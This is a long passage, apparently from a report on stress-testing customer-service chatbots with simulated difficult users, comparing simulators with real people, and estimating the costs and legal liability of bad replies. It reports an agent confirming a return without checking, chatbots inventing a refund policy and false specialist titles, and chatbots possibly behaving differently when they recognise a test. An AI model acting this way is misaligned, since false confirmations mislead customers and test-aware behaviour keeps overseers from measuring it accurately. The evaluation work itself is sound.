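Holding information back was the tactic StressSim's search favoured most consistently, and people often do it without meaning any harm. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated a user who does only this. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and broke each into pieces. One is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies one fact per message. GPT-4o-mini picks the fact that best fits the conversation and rephrases it.

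A chatbot told that Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour can already answer "three hours". When it is then told that some melt, it has to abandon that answer and start again, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours.

The 15 models ranged from small open models to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tasks included writing code, querying databases, calling tools and summarising documents. When the request came in pieces, average performance was 39% lower than when it came all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on tool-calling tasks fell from 97.8 to 36.3. Models given all the pieces together as a list kept 95.1% of their performance, so rewording did not cause the drop. Extra reasoning did not help either, as the two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the rest. The reasoning models' replies were a third longer on average, and Laban and Hayashi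 found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

The models typically attempted a full answer too early, guessed the missing details, and then kept relying on that answer after receiving new facts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

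Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the loss to unreliability rather than lack of ability. They ran each request ten times and defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled.

On tasks marked simply right or wrong, however, these measures exaggerate the contrast. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when the request is complete, but in only three of ten when it comes in pieces. Its 90th percentile score is 100 in both cases, so its measured aptitude does not fall, even though it now fails in most runs. Its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

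Laban and Hayashi concede that a simulated user who reveals one fact at a time can seem unrealistic and even adversarial. But their user always supplies every fact in the end and stays on the subject. The chatbot also gets several tries, since the conversation stops as soon as it gives a correct answer. Laban and Hayashi think chatbots probably do worse in real conversations of this kind.

Later studies found the same effect. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their performance. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), the untreated models lost at least 31% on maths problems. Access to documents doesn't prevent the loss either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), every retrieval method lost quality when the question came in pieces, and the best method lost the most. With complete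 questions, Llama-3.3-70B was 5.1 points ahead of a Gemma model, but the two were level when the questions were split.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind DGSlow) provides the most recent evidence. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three other models on the same six kinds of task. The drop in score when requests came in pieces varied greatly by model and task, and a high score on complete requests didn't predict a small drop. In about a third of the 2,989 request-model pairs, the model did clearly worse when the request came in pieces, meaning that a correct answer became wrong or a graded score fell by at least 0.10.

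Their main experiment bears on an older question, whether a chatbot's bad replies make its later ones worse. They replayed each conversation with the user's messages unchanged, replaced each of the chatbot's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the chatbot write its final answer again. If its earlier guesses had been hurting the final answer, the new answer should be better.

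Replacing every reply with neutral text raised the score by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample the gain was 0.069, and it was almost the same, 0.068, when the neutral text was as long as the replies it replaced, so the benefit didn't come from having less to read. The average gain may be so small because deleting every reply removes useful work along with bad guesses.

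Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time with a neutral one. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of that is probably luck, because all the conversations began as failures and each had about six chances to improve. Still, the experiment supports Niu and Bansal's worry that one bad reply can spoil what follows.

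### Disputing an answer that was right

A user can also supply every fact and then refuse to believe the answer. To test this, the simulated person asks a question with a known answer and objects to the reply without offering new evidence. The share of correct answers that the chatbot then retracts is a misleading measure on its own, because a chatbot that never changed an answer would get a perfect score and be impossible to correct.

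The tester therefore has to dispute wrong answers as well. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right. When the tester objects to every answer, the chatbot abandons 20 of the correct ones and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which leaves 70 right. The score falls by only 10, even though the chatbot abandoned a quarter of its correct answers after a groundless objection. Some answers would have changed anyway, so the control is a neutral request to answer the question again.

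An agent with tools can make a mistake by holding firm or by giving in. In the kimi-k2.6 conversation, the customer asked the agent to confirm that the return had gone through, and the agent repeatedly did so without checking. After an objection, the tester wants the agent to check the order again and give an answer that matches it.

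## Checking that the simulated person behaves like a real one

In all of these whole-conversation tests a program played the user, so they predict trouble with real users only if the program behaves much as real users do. That comes down to four questions:

- Does each message read as if a person wrote it?
- Does the simulated person keep a plausible goal throughout?
- Do real users behave this way?
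- How often do they?

A simulated person can pass some of these questions and fail others in the same conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation in which GPT-4o plays a shop customer who wants to exchange a luggage set for a red one. The messages are fluent, and the customer keeps pursuing the exchange throughout. But when the first attempt to find the account fails, the customer wonders about being cursed with bad luck and offers an email address with fingers crossed. A person playing the same customer just typed "Liam Thomas 85049". GPT-4o's customer passes the first two questions and probably fails the third.

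### What sentence similarity leaves out

Single-message attacks usually check realism by measuring how similar the altered message is to the original. This doesn't fully answer any of the four questions. DGSlow's odd sentence "I take pretty much only fish" presumably passed its similarity check. A very similar message can also express a different goal, as when a request for a table on Monday becomes a request for a table on Tuesday.

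In live simulation there is no original message to compare with, and comparing the simulated message with one from a real customer would miss most of what matters. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent asks for a name and postcode. The human customer writes "Daiki Johnson 80273", and GPT-4o writes "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." The two messages contain the same facts, so a sentence encoder would probably rate them as similar. Yet the human conversation took eight turns and the simulated one took three, because the human gave information only when the agent asked for it. Comparing two messages also can't show how many customers write like either of them.

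### Human checks of the difficult customers

Sharma and colleagues had two people check the language model that decides whether a StressSim conversation is valid. They sampled 100 conversations, about half of which the model had marked valid, and gave both people the same criteria as the model. The table shows agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Criterion | Model and first person | Model and second person | The two people |
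|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.729 | 0.968 | 0.768 |
| Customer supplies every detail | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.525 |
| Valid overall | 0.679 | 0.840 | 0.839 |

Agreement on overall validity is good, but agreement on whether the customer supplied every detail is much weaker, even between the two people. On this second question, the model mostly erred by rejecting conversations that people accepted, which Sharma and colleagues consider the safer kind of error. These rejections could still make an agent look worse than it is. The model counts a detail only if the customer states or confirms it before the agent supplies it, so it could reject a successful conversation because the agent helpfully looked up a missing order number.

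Shim and colleagues asked nine people to compare their simulated difficult customers with simpler ones, which a language model played from a description in its prompt. For each of 30 scenarios, three people read a pair of conversations and chose the one in which the difficult behaviour seemed more realistic. They preferred Shim and colleagues' customers about 70% of the time across single behaviours and combinations of two. For single behaviours, the figure ranged from 66.7% for digression to 100% for incomplete messages. The digression result would be 20 of 30 scenarios, which is weak evidence of a preference.

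Neither check included a conversation with a real customer. The people checking StressSim applied a definition of a valid customer, and Shim and colleagues' annotators picked the better of two imitations. An exaggerated outburst might win such a comparison because it displays the behaviour more clearly. *ImpactBench* has the same limitation, since its internal experts rated simulated users for realism. Such checks are good at finding broken scripts, but they often miss a simulated customer who seems believable but is unlike any real one.

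### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues (not the team that listed simulators' faults) compared simulated users with real ones, which these checks do not do. They measured the simulation gap, which is the difference between the two in behavior and in the results they produce. They replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 adults in the United States and kept the tasks, the scoring and the agent (GPT-5.2) the same. Three separate groups each worked through all 165 airline and retail tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Each person read a description of the customer, played that customer in a chat window, and answered a survey about the agent. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

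To compare behaviour, Zhou and colleagues counted features such as polite words, very short messages and expressions of doubt. If a feature has the value *M* for a simulator and *H* for people, its similarity score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

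Averaging these scores gives four measures of behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. A fifth measure compares survey answers. The sixth, calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, taken across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The overall index is the mean of all six, with calibration error converted to a score out of 100.

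| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Survey | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
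| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31. Outside the GPT series, stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers.

The human survey score of 97.4 is suspiciously high, because people often disagree about the same assistant. In *SimulatorArena*, pairs of people used the same assistant to write a document on the same topic, and 41.9% of the pairs gave ratings more than one point apart on a ten-point scale. If the human score compares group averages, where individual differences cancel out, the simulators faced a harder test. But replacing 97.4 with DeepSeek-V3.1's survey score of 74.3 would still give a human index of 88.8, so the gap doesn't depend on the high human survey score.

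The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give their details early. GPT-4o's customers responded to setbacks by politely suggesting something else, whereas people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves. When the agent opened the wrong reservation in one airline task, the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while the simulated customer apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation.

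The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Tests with an ordinary simulated customer may therefore overstate an agent's performance even before the customer is made difficult.

Simulators also generally gave the agent higher survey ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance higher by 18%, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had finished the task. A tester who uses the same model to simulate the customer and rate the agent therefore risks making the conversation too easy and the ratings too high.

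People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The check may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer who is told that a return has gone through can't see whether the agent submitted it.

The participants were paid to act and had no real flight or money at stake. GPT-5 also screened their conversations for poor acting. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If it tended to reject people who were terse or strayed from their instructions, the remaining sample was more cooperative than the participants as a whole, and the simulation gap is larger than measured.

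### Errors that cancel in the average

Ordinary simulated customers don't make every task look easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared people with simulated users on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played four of the customers, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

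The simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50% by design, and participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time, a difference of 4.8 points. The average error per level was larger, at 15.1 points, because simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those that had succeeded in three of five runs.

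Part of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, and then counts as one that always fails. Five new simulated runs would probably include some successes. The simulated figures appear to come from the same five runs that sorted the tasks, so some error would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulator. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this error would average about 8.6 points. It wouldn't explain the result for moderate tasks, where new simulated runs should succeed about 57% of the time and people succeeded 39.0% of the time.

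The choice of simulator also affected the results. The same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference of nearly 9 points is larger than the average effect of any of Shim and colleagues' four difficult customers on τ-bench. Researchers who change both the simulator model and the customer's behaviour could mistake one effect for the other.

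### Users whom the simulator represents badly

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups. In the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age range available in all four countries.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average error of simulation, in points |
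|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Success rates differed significantly between speakers of Standard American English and African American English, after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but not between countries. The gap between the two American groups was larger among older people. Among those aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of African American English speakers, though the second group had only 22 people.

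The study can't show how much of this comes from dialect itself, because the researchers selected participants by race and dialect together, and people don't always write to a shop in the dialect they speak at home. Whatever the cause, the same simulated customer was used to represent all these groups, and it matched some of them noticeably less well than others. The sorting problem described above affects every group in the same way, so it can't easily explain the differences between them.

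Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, to decide who had caused each failure.

| Cause of the failure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

People playing customers misunderstood their instructions, were ambiguous, or carried out only part of the task. Some of these mistakes come from acting out someone else's errand, since a real customer is less likely to forget what she wanted to return. But real customers also misread order numbers and give the wrong date.

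This is a problem for tests that require goal preservation, because the conversations they discard include much of what goes wrong with real people. StressSim's simulated customer may make a deliberate mistake but must eventually supply every detail. An agent that does well with such customers has shown that it can handle awkward behaviour, but it needs a separate test of whether it can notice that a customer has given the wrong order number.

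### Attempts to make simulators more lifelike

The easiest remedy is to describe real behaviour in the simulator's prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Share of messages containing | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
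| Uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Dashes | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Frustration or other emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| A change of approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The new prompt made the customer less polite but far too uncertain, and the instruction to show frustration didn't increase it. The similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulator had represented worst.

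A simulator behaves more like a real person when it has a profile of one particular person. *SimulatorArena* contains 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or for writing documents. The tutoring students wrote an average of 15.5 words per message. GPT-4o, simulating those students, averaged 87.6 words when it received only the problem and the conversation so far. It averaged 23.5 when it also reasoned before writing and had a profile of how the student interacted, including typical message length.

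The profiles also made simulated conversations a better guide to people's opinions of the assistants. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings (1 means exactly the same order) rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. Profiles that covered only writing style had little effect, while the way students interacted with the tutor mattered most. Testers should therefore focus more on when the simulated person asks, objects or gives up than on adding typos.

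These correlations are probably higher than a tester could expect with new users. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator then imitated, so the profile already reflected how that person had behaved. The correlations also compare only the order of the assistants, so a simulator could rank nine assistants exactly as people do while overrating all of them by the same amount.

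Another approach is to train the simulator on what real users write. *Flipping the Dialogue* reported that assistants did worse with such a model, UserLM-8B, than with GPT-4o as the simulated user. A lower score alone can't show that a simulator is more realistic, because an incoherent simulated user lowers scores too. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, UserLM-8B had a similarity index of only 62.0 and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The agent did worse with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM-8B's difficulty in following complex instructions. It may be better suited to open-ended chat than to playing a scripted customer.

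Training the simulator worked better than prompting it in *AutoSim* (2026), which studies people using a conversational search engine. The ordinary simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. *AutoSim* tried asking for short messages, repeatedly revising the prompt, and providing examples of real messages, but a program could still tell real sessions from simulated ones in every case. Changing the simulator's weights closed the gap and removed a bias in the evaluation that prompting had not removed.

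A simulator may match the average user but resemble few real ones. Suppose half of a company's customers write 3 words at a time and the other half write 30. A simulator that always writes 16 or 17 words matches the average but writes like neither group. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting behaviour into clusters and comparing how often real and simulated users fall into each. Across the 24 simulators it tested on coding and writing tasks, it found a large overall gap between simulated and real users, which varied with the model and the kind of behaviour. Combining two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than using either alone.

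The right mixture also depends on the subject. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of chatbot use. The simulators had particular trouble reproducing the friction real users bring to a conversation, and their performance varied by area. A company that has checked its simulator on refund conversations therefore needs to check it again before using it to simulate someone who wants help with a cover letter.

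### How common the difficult behaviour is

Shim and colleagues took their patterns for incomplete messages directly from logs of real chats. Their evidence for impatience and digression came largely from research on customers dealing with human staff, who may behave differently with a chatbot. These sources show that such customers exist, but not how common they are. Some combinations of these behaviors are probably rare, since Shim and colleagues note that an impatient customer wants quick service and so is unlikely to make small talk.

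Zhou and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how many customers express frustration or other emotion. On the 50 tasks used for the prompt experiment, 1.3% of people's messages contained words that express such emotion. The share of customers may differ, because each sends several messages. If every message had an independent 1.3% chance, about 10% of eight-message conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower than 10%, since one angry customer tends to send several angry messages, but it could be higher in real service, where people have something at stake.

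Word counts would miss some difficult users, such as a playful user who gives absurd answers in a serious tone, or an evasive one who politely avoids the question. To find these users, a company needs people to read a random sample of its own conversations, using written definitions of hostile, evasive and playful behaviour. If they find no case of one of these behaviours in 300 conversations, its true rate is probably below 1%. Even a large sample misses customers who gave up on the chatbot long ago and now telephone instead.

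Once a company knows the rate, it can estimate the effect on its service. In Sharma and colleagues' retail tests, the agent kimi-k2.6 succeeded 55.2% of the time with ordinary simulated customers and 27.2% with StressSim's. If 2% of customers were as difficult as StressSim's and the rest were ordinary, the overall success rate would be

0.98 × 55.2% + 0.02 × 27.2% = 54.6%

This is a fall of about half a point. If 20% of customers were that difficult, the rate would be 49.6%. In real use, the rate would fall by the 28 points seen under attack only if every customer behaved like StressSim's.

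Even 2% may be too high an estimate of how many real people behave like an optimised customer. StressSim's customer is tuned to one agent and one task, so it doesn't represent a personality that a fixed share of people have. Many people hold back an order number, but far fewer would do so on exactly the task and at the moment where it does the most damage.

### Whether the chatbot can recognise a simulated user

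A chatbot that detects that a user is simulated might behave differently from how it would with a customer, for example by checking its work more carefully. The test would then not measure how the chatbot behaves with customers.

Software can detect differences between simulated and real users. In *AutoSim*, a trained program given one real and one simulated message would correctly pick out the simulated one 88% of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' data, dashes alone would be a strong clue, since GPT-5-mini used them in 59% of its messages and people used them in 1.7% of theirs.

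A target chatbot is not trained to recognise simulated users, and it could notice that a message looks artificial without changing what it does. The tester therefore needs to check both recognition and behaviour. To test recognition, the tester can show the chatbot a mixture of real and simulated conversations and ask which are which. To test behaviour, the tester can rewrite the simulated messages in the style of real ones, keeping every fact in the same order, and run the tasks again. If the chatbot's success rate or its habit of checking before acting changes, style is affecting the result, possibly because the chatbot recognises simulated users or because it is sensitive to wording in general. Where the chatbot's reasoning is available, the tester can also search it for remarks about being in a test, but finding none is only weak evidence that the chatbot did not notice.

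Using an ordinary simulated customer as a control only partly solves the problem. The difficult customer may look more like a test, especially if it makes a series of strange requests. The chatbot would then recognize the test more often with the difficult customer than with the ordinary one, which would distort the comparison.

### A checking procedure

The checks below begin with the cheapest. The later ones need real conversations or human participants.

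1. **Read the failures.** Check that the customer kept the goal and supplied what the task needed, and read some discarded conversations as well. If the customer caused many of the failures, the success rates have to be calculated again before anyone interprets them.

2. **Change the model that plays the customer.** Run both the ordinary and the difficult customer with a second model. If the difference between them disappears, the weakness may be real, but it depends on the habits of one simulator. The report should then name that simulator and make no claim about difficult customers in general. A second simulator can also give early warning of trouble with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), testing assistants with simulators they had not trained with reproduced the pattern found with human participants.

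3. **Mix simulated conversations with real ones.** Take difficult conversations from the company's logs, remove personal details, and ask people to pick out the simulated ones. If they do much better than chance, the attack has found a fault that a developer can investigate, but not yet one that customers are likely to meet.

4. **Have people use the same tactics.** Tell participants, for instance, to hold back the order number until the agent asks for it, and compare them with participants who have the same task and no such instruction. If the chatbot copes, its failure probably came from how the simulator wrote its messages. With 100 conversations in each group, the margin of error on the difference is up to about 14 points, so this would confirm a 28-point fall but could easily miss a 5-point one.

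5. **Count the behaviour in real conversations.** If the tactic is absent or the company has no logs, the result remains a worst case and gives no estimate of failures in service.

6. **Compare ordinary simulated customers with people.** Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. If people rank the chatbots in the same order but have different success rates, the simulator is still useful for choosing between chatbots. If the order changes, it isn't. The comparison should also be separate for each main group of users, because a good average fit can hide a poor fit for some of them.

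7. **Test for recognition.** If the chatbot behaves differently when the same facts arrive in a more human style, neither success rate is a safe guide to service. The tester should rewrite the simulated messages and repeat the test, or rely on the conversations with people.

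## What worse replies cost once an assistant is deployed

A person who sabotages a conversation with a chatbot usually gets the bad reply himself. For this reason, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, consider it unclear how the messages found by studies that search for ways to draw toxic replies could harm ordinary users.

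The objection that bad replies harm only the attacker is mostly right for a persona chatbot. If an attacker makes one ramble about IRC, nobody else has to read the result. Once an assistant is deployed, bad replies can harm other people too. Sincere customers may happen to write the way the attacker did and get bad replies themselves. The company pays for the replies and may have to honour what they promise. Later users may talk to a chatbot that has since been trained on the conversation, and strangers may read replies that appear in public. The attacker may also benefit from a bad reply, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into a discount.

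### Customers who do by accident what the attacker did on purpose

A sincere customer who holds back an order number until the wrong moment can cause the same failure as an attacker, and the customer bears the loss. The number of extra failures depends on how much difficult behaviour lowers the success rate and how many customers behave that way.

Sharma and colleagues found that gemini-3.8-flash succeeded in 0.588 of retail conversations with an ordinary simulated customer and 0.384 with StressSim's optimised one. If a share *s* of customers are difficult, then in every 10,000 conversations

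added failures = 10,000 × *s* × (0.588 − 0.384) = 2,040 × *s*

This assumes that difficult customers have the same errands as everyone else and fail as often as StressSim's customer, and that everyone else succeeds as often as the ordinary simulated customer. The last column of the table replaces StressSim's customer with the hand-written one who asks for unavailable things, for whom the success rate was 0.544.

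| Share of difficult customers | Added failures, StressSim's customer | Added failures, unavailable requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 20 | 4 |
| 5% | 102 | 22 |
| 20% | 408 | 88 |
| 100% | 2,040 | 440 |

The share of difficult customers is by far the most uncertain number here, since only rough estimates of it exist. Raising it from 0.1% to 20% multiplies the number of added failures by 200. Each success rate comes from 250 conversations. If the conversations are independent, the margin of error on the fall of 0.204 is a little under 0.09, so a share of 1% would add between about 12 and 29 failures.

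The kind of difficulty also matters. None of the four hand-written behaviours changed this agent's success rate on retail tasks by more than chance could explain. So there is little evidence that customers who are merely angry or chatty would make this agent fail more often on these tasks.

If every customer were ordinary, 4,120 of 10,000 conversations would fail. If one customer in five were as difficult as StressSim's, that total would rise by only about a tenth. For a more reliable assistant that failed in 200 of 10,000 conversations with ordinary customers, the total would rise by about a tenth if only 1% of customers were difficult, assuming difficult behaviour lowered its success rate by the same 0.204.

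The benchmark scores every failure as zero, so these counts can't be converted into money lost. A customer who has to ask again loses a few minutes, but one who wrongly believes the agent submitted a return may lose the price of the item. Seshadri and colleagues found lower success rates among older speakers of African American English, which suggests that the losses may also fall mainly on certain groups.

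### The bill for longer replies

A company that runs its chatbot on another firm's model typically pays per token, at a higher price for output than for input. A longer reply therefore adds to the bill when the model generates it and again at every later turn, when it is part of the dialogue history included in the input.

Here is an invented company, with round prices chosen for illustration rather than taken from any provider:

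- 10,000 conversations a day, with ten replies in each
- 200 tokens in an ordinary reply
- $10 per million tokens written and $2 per million tokens read
- 1% of replies double in length, at random points in the conversation

If 1% of the company's 100,000 daily replies double in length, the model writes 200,000 extra tokens a day, which cost $2. It rereads this extra text for each later reply in the conversation, of which there are 4.5 on average, so it also reads 900,000 extra tokens, which cost $1.80. The total is $3.80 a day, or about $1,400 a year, and would be $38 a day at ten times these prices. At any price, doubling the length of 1% of replies raises the cost of written tokens by 1%, provided those replies are of average length.

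An attacker would also have trouble running up a large bill this way. In one experiment, DGSlow added about 24 tokens to T5's average reply. At $10 per million output tokens, an attacker would need about 4.2 million such messages to add $1,000 to the bill. Asking the chatbot for a long story would be far more efficient and wouldn't require searching for the right words.

Agents that use tools can waste steps as well as words. In Shim and colleagues' tests, requests for unavailable things made GPT-4.1-nano run out of steps more often. Each step is another call to the model, which processes the conversation again. They measured steps rather than money, so any estimate of what this adds to a real company's bill would be a guess.

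### Failed conversations and second attempts

Failures probably cost the company more than the longer replies do. If 1% of the invented company's customers were as difficult as StressSim's, it would have about 20 more failures a day. If each ended with a $5 call to a member of staff, those failures would cost $102 a day. Both the 1% and the $5 are assumptions. The longer replies would cost more only if each failure cost less than about 19 cents.

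Some customers will try the chatbot again instead of calling, and the company pays for each attempt. Sharma and colleagues report a pass@4 of 0.788 with the ordinary customer, which means that four attempts at the same task would all fail about 21% of the time. With StressSim's customer, the figure is 33%. These rates are high because some tasks are much harder than others. If every task had the same 0.588 chance of success, four independent attempts would all fail only 3% of the time.

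Real customers may get worse results than these tests suggest, because each test conversation starts with a clean database, while a real customer's second attempt starts from whatever the first one left behind. If the agent cancelled the wrong booking, it now has to undo that mistake as well as complete the original request.

The agent may also hand a customer over to staff on its own initiative. In Shim and colleagues' early trial, which allowed this, GPT-4.1-mini handed over impatient customers more often than cooperative ones, by 29 in every 100. If 1% of the invented company's customers were that impatient, its staff would receive about 29 extra conversations a day. These would cost more than the 20 failures above, although many of those customers might be better served.

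### Whether people stop using the chatbot

A bad reply could also make customers lose trust in the chatbot and telephone the company the next time they need help. The experiments described so far provide little evidence about this, because simulated customers have no later requests to make, and paid participants have a reason to finish their assigned task even if they stop trusting the chatbot.

Customers can also trust a chatbot that has failed them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people judged most conversations that failed the automated check to be successful, and some of them presumably left satisfied, believing a return had been processed when it had not. Their trust would fall only when the refund didn't arrive, after they had already reported being satisfied in any survey at the end of the chat. Complaints and abandoned chats are therefore poor measures of how often an assistant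 fails.

Companies' reactions are better documented. When a German consumer association complained about false statements by a clinic's chatbot, the clinic switched the chatbot off at once and brought it back with new restrictions. After a chatbot at a Canadian car dealer made a mistaken offer, the dealer decided that only human employees would present such offers. In both cases, the company withdrew the chatbot from part of its job after one error, at least for a time. Both mistakes led to a lawsuit or a news story, so these cases are a poor guide to how most companies react.

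A company could measure the effect on customers by releasing an improved version to a random half of them and counting how many in each half use the chatbot again within a month. Comparing customers whose conversations failed with those whose conversations succeeded would be misleading, because customers with complicated requests have more failed conversations and may prefer the telephone anyway.

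### Statements the company has to answer for

When a chatbot on a company's website invents a refund policy, a customer can't easily tell it from the real one. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, the invented policy carries the same authority as a genuine one. If the customer acts on it, a court may have to decide who pays.

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

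Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduction within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline until February 2023. An employee then conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. It also found no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

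The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The decision contains two C$10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been C$670.88. The sum is small, but the airline also spent staff time on months of emails and a legal defence.

Moffatt asked this chatbot an ordinary question, without attacking it, and believed the answer. The case therefore shows that a company can be liable for a bad reply, whatever caused it. It doesn't show how a language model fails, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It also doesn't settle whether contract terms could protect a company, because the airline relied on terms that it never submitted as evidence.

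### The clinic with the imaginary specialists

A judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, dated 12 May 2026, goes further in one respect. It concerns a clinic that offers cosmetic treatments. The clinic's two managing directors practise there as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", and neither is a medical specialist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that complained about the clinic, has published the judgment.

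On 3 April 2025, the clinic's chatbot answered three questions about them. It said yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked which specialist title they held, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, and when asked simply whether they were specialists, it said they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles don't exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

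The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers weren't the clinic's own conduct. It also said that the developer had used only text from the clinic's website, which contained no false claim about the two doctors, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The court held that the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. It noted that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers afterwards by instructing the chatbot to respond neutrally to questions about specialists and filtering out the German word for "specialist". In the court's view, this showed that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for its answers.

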